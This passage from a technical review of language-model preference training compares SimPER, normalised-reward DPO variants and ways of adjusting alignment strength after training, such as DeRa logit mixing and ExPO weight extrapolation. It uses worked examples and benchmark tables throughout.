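Setting k to 1 gives SimPER. As k approaches zero, the objective becomes the gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, and every answer's gradient has the same weight. A higher k concentrates training on answers that are already likely under the policy. A chosen answer with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token gets 4.5 times the weight of one that averages −2 when k is 1, and about 1,800 times the weight when k is 5.

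There is no obvious reason why a beta of 1 should be best for every model and dataset. ORPO and ASFT also started without a beta, and both improved when Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it. SimPER might improve in the same way, but it would then have a hyperparameter to tune.

### No control over deviation

If a DPO model has drifted too far from its starting point, a practitioner can usually raise beta. With SimPO, lowering gamma makes training on each pair fade earlier. With SimPER, the only options are to lower the learning rate or make fewer updates. These can work, as they did for Olmo 3, but they slow learning on every pair, whereas beta and gamma also determine when training on a particular pair fades.

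In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU, which ignores pairs beyond a threshold, gamma. They used no explicit regularisation. The method learned well, but they still observed over-optimisation and kept gamma as a hyperparameter.

Noisy labels could be a particular problem for SimPER. In the arithmetic experiment by Hiss and colleagues, a high beta prevented DPO from damaging the model, and SimPER has no equivalent setting. SimPER also pushes hardest on likely answers, so if a pair is mislabelled and the policy is confident in the better answer, it strongly lowers that answer's probability.

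SimPER models don't necessarily drift further. SimPO has no reference model either, and Ahrabian and colleagues found little extra divergence in its best model. SimPER's mathematics scores are also reassuring. But Xiao and colleagues did not report the KL divergence of their models. They tested a version of SimPER with a reference model in the reward, which did worse on most benchmarks, but this isn't the same as adding a penalty with an adjustable strength.

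### Two conflicting verdicts

Liao and colleagues report that SimPER scores about the same as RMiPO on AlpacaEval 2, while Fan and colleagues call SimPER's performance unsatisfactory. Neither paper provides strong evidence.

Liao and colleagues report the same AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores for SimPER as the original paper on all four models. They almost certainly copied these scores, so the close result is not independent confirmation. The two papers also share an author. Liao and colleagues' other benchmark results appear to be new and are less favourable to SimPER. The table shows IFEval scores from both papers. The absolute levels differ between the papers, so only the order within each row is informative.

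| Model and evaluation | DPO | SimPO | SimPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct, original | 22.9 | 37.5 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct, later | 51.8 | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, original | 44.6 | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, later | 67.6 | 65.0 | 65.9 |

SimPER scored higher than DPO in the original evaluation but lower in the later one. In the later evaluation, the average scores of SimPER and SimPO over six benchmarks were within about 0.1 points on both models. Liao and colleagues say that SimPER's training was not very stable in practice, but give no measurements of this.

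Fan and colleagues did retrain SimPER, though only once. The next table compares their length-controlled win rates for Mistral-Instruct with those in the SimPER paper.

| Method | SimPER paper | xi-DPO paper | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1% | 19.0% | +1.9 |
| DPO | 26.8% | 20.3% | −6.5 |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 30.2% | −1.9 |
| SimPER | 37.8% | 24.3% | −13.5 |

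The scores for DPO and SimPO are lower too, so the evaluations probably differ, but SimPER's score dropped far more than either. The learning rate is another possible cause. Fan and colleagues used 6e-7, as they did for xi-DPO, and didn't try the other three values that SimPER's developers had searched. If a different learning rate would recover most of the 13.5 points, SimPER is quite sensitive to its main remaining setting. If not, the published result may be hard to reproduce.

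They blame the missing reward margin, but that explanation is unconvincing for Mistral-Instruct, which did almost as well when SimPO's margin, gamma, was zero. SimPER also differs from xi-DPO in much more than the margin. Training this model at all four learning rates with two seeds each would take about 130 GPU-hours and would probably settle the question. Until someone does that, SimPER is worth including in a small search, but it isn't a safe choice for a single run.

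### Normalised rewards

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that, because the normalising total Z cancels out of the DPO loss, nothing in the loss keeps the pair's combined probability steady. The pair can then lose probability to answers outside the data, as in the three-answer example from Liu and colleagues.

Their remedy is to add a penalty to length-normalised DPO or SimPO, giving N-DPO and N-SimPO:

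penalty = lambda × (log[(p(chosen) + p(rejected)) / (ref p(chosen) + ref p(rejected))])²

Here p is an answer's inverse perplexity, as in SimPER, and "ref" marks the reference model's values. Lambda weights this penalty rather than an SFT loss, which would always push the chosen answer up. The penalty pushes both answers up if their total has fallen and down if it has risen.

For the worked pair, the total is 0.407 + 0.333 = 0.740, compared with 0.736 under the reference model. At a lambda of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.0000025. In the variant where the log-probability falls to −105 for the chosen answer and −103 for the rejected one, the total drops to 0.626 and the penalty is 0.0026. With beta at 1, the penalty's push on the chosen answer in this variant is about 4% of N-DPO's preference push.

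These totals are not probabilities, though, because the inverse perplexities of all possible answers don't add up to one. During training, the worked pair's combined probability fell by a factor of about 2,600, while its normalised total rose by 0.5%. The penalty therefore keeps the model's average confidence per token steady, which may be useful, but it doesn't stop probability from moving to unseen answers.

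Im and colleagues compared N-DPO with the same loss at lambda 0, which isolates the penalty's effect on length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Lambda 0 | N-DPO | N-DPO in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.2% | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.5% | 29.4% | 25.0% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 7.3% | 8.0% | 9.9% |

The penalty added 0.7 to 1.9 points. But the N-DPO scores differ by 1.9 to 4.4 points between the paper's two tables, so these gains are weak evidence.

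N-DPO also preserved other abilities better than DPO. On Llama, the average score on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rose by 3.0 points with N-DPO and fell by 3.3 with DPO. The paper gives no lambda 0 results for these benchmarks, so the improvement may come from length normalisation.

A few tokens account for much of the fall in likelihood. In Llama answers after DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each answer had typically dropped by about 10. This may explain why DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen answers less likely. The penalty reduced these extreme drops on Llama, but on Mistral they were larger under N-DPO than under DPO, possibly because N-DPO used a learning rate three times as high there.

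The method adds a hyperparameter, lambda, as Im and colleagues acknowledge. They searched 9 combinations of settings for DPO and 45 for N-DPO, because for the latter they also tried five values of lambda. The N-SimPO search took 48 runs, even with beta fixed at the best value from the SimPO search. N-SimPO also uses a reference model, which SimPO does not.

The claim that N-DPO is robust to lambda is based on reward accuracy, which changed by at most 1.3 points between lambda values of 0.025 and 0.1. However, beta and learning rate were retuned for each lambda, and reward accuracy is an unreliable guide to answer quality. The best lambda also differed for each of the three models: 0.1 for Mistral, 0.025 for Llama and 0.05 for OLMo.

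## Changing the strength after training

SimPER gives users no direct control over how far the policy moves from its starting point, and changing DPO's beta requires a new training run. But users can adjust a finished model by combining it with the model that training started from. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of this called DeRa, which uses one trained model to approximate the results of training with many values of beta.

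### One model for many betas

In the DPO derivation, the best policy at a given beta was

best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

Now divide beta by a number s, the strength (the papers call it lambda). This multiplies the exponent by s, which is the same as raising the exponential to the power s:

exp(s × r(y) / beta) = [exp(r(y) / beta)]^s = [Z × best(y) / ref(y)]^s

The factor Z^s is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The best policy at beta/s is therefore proportional to

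ref(y) × [best(y) / ref(y)]^s = ref(y)^(1 − s) × best(y)^s

The formula no longer contains the reward, only the probabilities from the reference model and the trained policy. A strength of 0 gives the reference model, and 1 gives the trained policy. A strength of 2 is equivalent to halving beta.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every answer is one token long. The reference model gives A 80% and B 20%, and training at beta 0.1 has moved both to 50%. At s = 2, A gets a weight of 0.5²/0.8 = 0.3125 and B gets a weight of 0.5²/0.2 = 1.25. Dividing by their total of 1.5625 gives A 20% and B 80%.

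| Strength s | Equivalent beta | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.033 | 6% | 94% |

Training multiplied the odds of B by four, and each further step of 1 in s does so again.

### Where the identity is only approximate

Real answers have many tokens, and nobody can rescale probabilities over every possible answer. DeRa applies the formula to each token in turn by mixing the two models' logits:

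mixed logits = s × trained logits + (1 − s) × reference logits

Epsilon-DPO uses the same formula during training, with s about 1% above or below 1.

Mixing token by token ignores what comes later in the answer. Suppose answers have two tokens and the reference model gives A and B 50% each time. The trained policy does the same, except that after an initial A it picks A again 90% of the time. At s = 2, the exact formula starts 62% of answers with A, because the answer AA has become much more likely. DeRa starts only 50% with A, since both models give A a 50% probability as the first token.

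The identity also assumes that the trained policy is optimal for its beta, but DPO training on single labels often can't reach that optimum. In experiments on synthetic data, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) found that at intermediate penalties DPO did not move smoothly between the reference model and the optimal policy. For a real DPO model, s scales the change that training made, whether or not that change was optimal.

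Running both models roughly doubles generation time and memory, which is acceptable for a search. At the rates Mahadik and colleagues reported for an 8B model, testing five strengths with two models would take roughly 10 to 30 GPU-hours, whereas training at five betas would take 95 before any evaluation. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find promising strengths and then retraining only at those, which also avoids having to run two models in deployment.

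### Early tests against retrained models

The 2024 experiments used models that are now old and small. In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained T5-Large to summarise Reddit posts by reinforcement learning at a beta of 0.1. They then compared DeRa at strengths from 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at the corresponding betas, on 1,000 posts, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The two methods' win rates generally agreed, and both showed that a beta below 0.1 was better.

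The agreement was worse on a second measure, the share of labelled pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher average log-probability. On that measure, the gap between DeRa and the retrained models grew as s rose. When the summarisation experiment was repeated with DPO, the scores of mixed and retrained models were correlated, and this time DeRa pointed to a beta above 0.1.

The most useful early result for DPO came from Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained at a beta of 0.1. Its MT-Bench score peaked at an s near 1 but was almost as high at 0.5. Liu and colleagues guessed that an s of 0.5 would preserve more mathematical ability, and retrained the model at a beta of 0.2 to check.

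| Model | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | not given | 36.5% |
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7% |
| DPO retrained, beta 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0% |

Retraining recovered most of the lost performance in mathematics but slightly lowered the chat score. The MT-Bench sweep could not have shown the gain in mathematics, so anyone using DeRa to choose a beta should run every test that matters on the mixtures.

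### A 2025 test on DPO models

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained four base models with SFT and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table compares each DPO model with a DeRa mixture at a strength of 2.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | Same, DeRa | Arena-Hard: DPO | Same, DeRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
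| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |

DeRa clearly helped the two larger models. The results for the two smaller models are harder to interpret because their DeRa scores on AlpacaEval 2 match each other to two decimals on both the length-controlled and the raw win rate, which looks like a copying error. The Llama-3.2-3B scores are more doubtful than the other model's because Llama-3.2-3B improved a lot on Arena-Hard.

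The same paper contains a direct check of the identity, although Zhu and colleagues don't present it as one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO at a beta of 0.01, so a strength of 2 should match a model trained at 0.005. They also trained a model at 0.005, with the same learning rate.

| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta 0.01 | 25.2% | 45.5% |
| DPO retrained, beta 0.005 | 26.9% | 46.7% |
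| DeRa at strength 2, from beta 0.01 | 36.5% | 58.0% |

Halving beta in training changed little, while doubling the strength afterwards added more than 11 points on both benchmarks. Each row is a single training run, but the difference is too large to be ordinary noise. It probably arose because the DPO run was far from any optimum. DeRa doubles the change in the logits, whereas training at half the beta for the same number of updates may move the policy hardly any further than the original run did. For DPO, it is therefore better to treat s as a new setting than as a substitute for beta. On this model, retraining at beta/s, as advised, would have lost nearly all the gain.

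### Interpolating and extrapolating weights

A cheaper method mixes the models' weights instead of their logits:

new weights = starting weights + s × (trained weights − starting weights)

Mixing weights produces a single ordinary model, so generation takes no extra compute. If training has changed the weights only slightly, the logits depend almost linearly on s, and mixing weights and mixing logits give similar models. The models differ more as the change in weights grows. On Zephyr-7B, Liu and colleagues found that mixing weights worked but scored lower than mixing logits.

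Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, studied strengths above 1 under the name ExPO. Their parameter alpha equals s − 1. They took twelve released models, seven trained with DPO or repeated rounds of it and five with RLHF, and tried alpha from 0.1 to 0.5. They chose alpha by using a reward model to score answers to separate prompts, so they did not use the final benchmarks for selection. For a 7B model, this search needs only one 24 GB GPU.

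All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2, with length-controlled gains of 0.3 to 4.5 points. Most of these gains are individually within the benchmark's noise, but it is very unlikely that all twelve would improve by chance. Raw win rates rose by 4.4 points on average and length-controlled win rates by 2.1, so about half of the raw gain probably came from longer answers.

The size of the gain depends on the run being extrapolated. Zheng and colleagues trained a Zephyr SFT model with DPO on different shares of UltraFeedback, then extrapolated each resulting model.

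| Share of pairs used | Length-controlled win rate after DPO | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

With a fifth of the data, extrapolation matched or slightly beat the best result from the full dataset. Doubling the data to 40% removed most of the gain, which the scores before extrapolation would not have predicted. Zheng and colleagues think the model trained on 40% had learned to prefer long answers, because even a small alpha made its output much longer. Finding the best share by trial would save nothing, as the five runs together use 175% of the dataset.

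Raising either the learning rate or the number of epochs on the 20% subset improved the DPO model a little but lowered the best reward that extrapolation could reach. The best training settings for a model used as it is may therefore not be the best for one that will be extrapolated.

The method needs a trained model and the exact checkpoint it started from. Extrapolating between two separately trained chat models did not improve the result, and extrapolating between models built on different base models made the resulting model collapse. Large strengths also damage the model. In *LoX* (2025), a study of safety training on Llama models, an alpha of 1.25 lowered ratings for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Extrapolating only the largest components of the weight change did less harm.

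### Building the control into one model

*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) avoids storing two full models by inserting a copy of the first layer and training only that copy with DPO. The copy is set up so that it changes nothing before training. During generation, the input goes through the network once with the new layer and once without it, and the user mixes the two sets of logits. This still doubles the cache of intermediate results and slows generation.

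The next table shows how Qwen2.5-7B changed with the strength. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge.

| Strength | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 82.2% | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 77.8% | 7.53 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 72.7% | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 69.0% | 5.94 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 65.5% | 5.58 |

Every increase in strength lowered the mathematics score. But on Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K rose from 57.0% to 60.7% at a strength of 1 and fell to 54.7% at 2, so no single strength suits both models. The researchers attribute the weaker second-turn scores to training only on single-turn conversations. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeRa at a strength of 2 scored 8.28 on the second turn after ordinary DPO on the same data. Training only one layer may also contribute.

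Another option is to train a single model to imitate the mixture. Zhu and colleagues did this in 200 updates for a mixture of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and DeepScaleR, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning. At a strength of 1.5, the new model solved 41.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 37.5% for DeepScaleR, and its reasoning was slightly shorter. The difference in accuracy is about one of the 30 problems. At a strength of 10, accuracy fell to 29.6%. Each strength needs its own short training run.

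### Models that take beta as an input

A model could also learn to respond to beta directly if it were trained on many values and given the current one as input. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to several objectives at once, each with its own beta. It proves the same identity for model scores and uses it to handle the overall size of the betas, so the network receives only their relative sizes. With a single preference dataset, the one relative size is always 1, so the network learns nothing about beta and the method reduces to mixing with the starting model.

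The version that takes beta as an input was tested only on a small model for ranking web search results. The language-model experiments fixed beta at 0.1 and instead varied the weights on two objectives. On a 7B model, one run conditioned on the weights took 8,520 seconds, while separate runs for 11 sets of weights took 94,156 seconds in total. The two approaches covered the trade-off between objectives about equally well, as measured by the loss on preference labels, which is a poor guide to the quality of written answers.

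Later work seems to condition models on quantities other than beta. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to take a level of risk sensitivity as input, and the related methods it reviews mostly condition on reward weights. An obvious experiment would be to condition a language model on beta and train it on ordinary preference pairs, but there is little sign that anyone has published one.

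### What a change of strength cannot fix

All these methods move a model along the path between its starting point and its trained state, or further in the same direction. Gamma, lambda and the learning rate help determine that direction, so choosing them still requires training runs. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, DPO with a beta of 0.005 scored 26.9% on AlpacaEval 2 at a learning rate of 5e-7 and 6.1% at 5e-6. Reducing the strength of the model trained at 5e-6 would bring it back towards the SFT model, which scored 5.4%, but there is no reason to expect this to produce a model similar to the one trained at 5e-7.

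Raising the strength can also magnify a fall in the chosen answer's log-probability. In the earlier variant of the worked pair, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected one's by 23. Under the exact formula, a strength of 2 doubles Delta from 18 to 36, but it also lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by at least 10 from its starting value. An SFT term during training might have prevented the original fall.

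The training beta still matters. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), which chooses tokens using both a DPO model and its SFT starting point, found that models trained at larger betas performed worse under every decoding method tested.

There is even less evidence for SimPO, since none of these experiments used a SimPO model and little else seems to have been published. Users can mix a SimPO model with its starting checkpoint in the same way, but SimPO's loss contains no reference model, so a strength of s does not correspond to training at beta/s even in theory.
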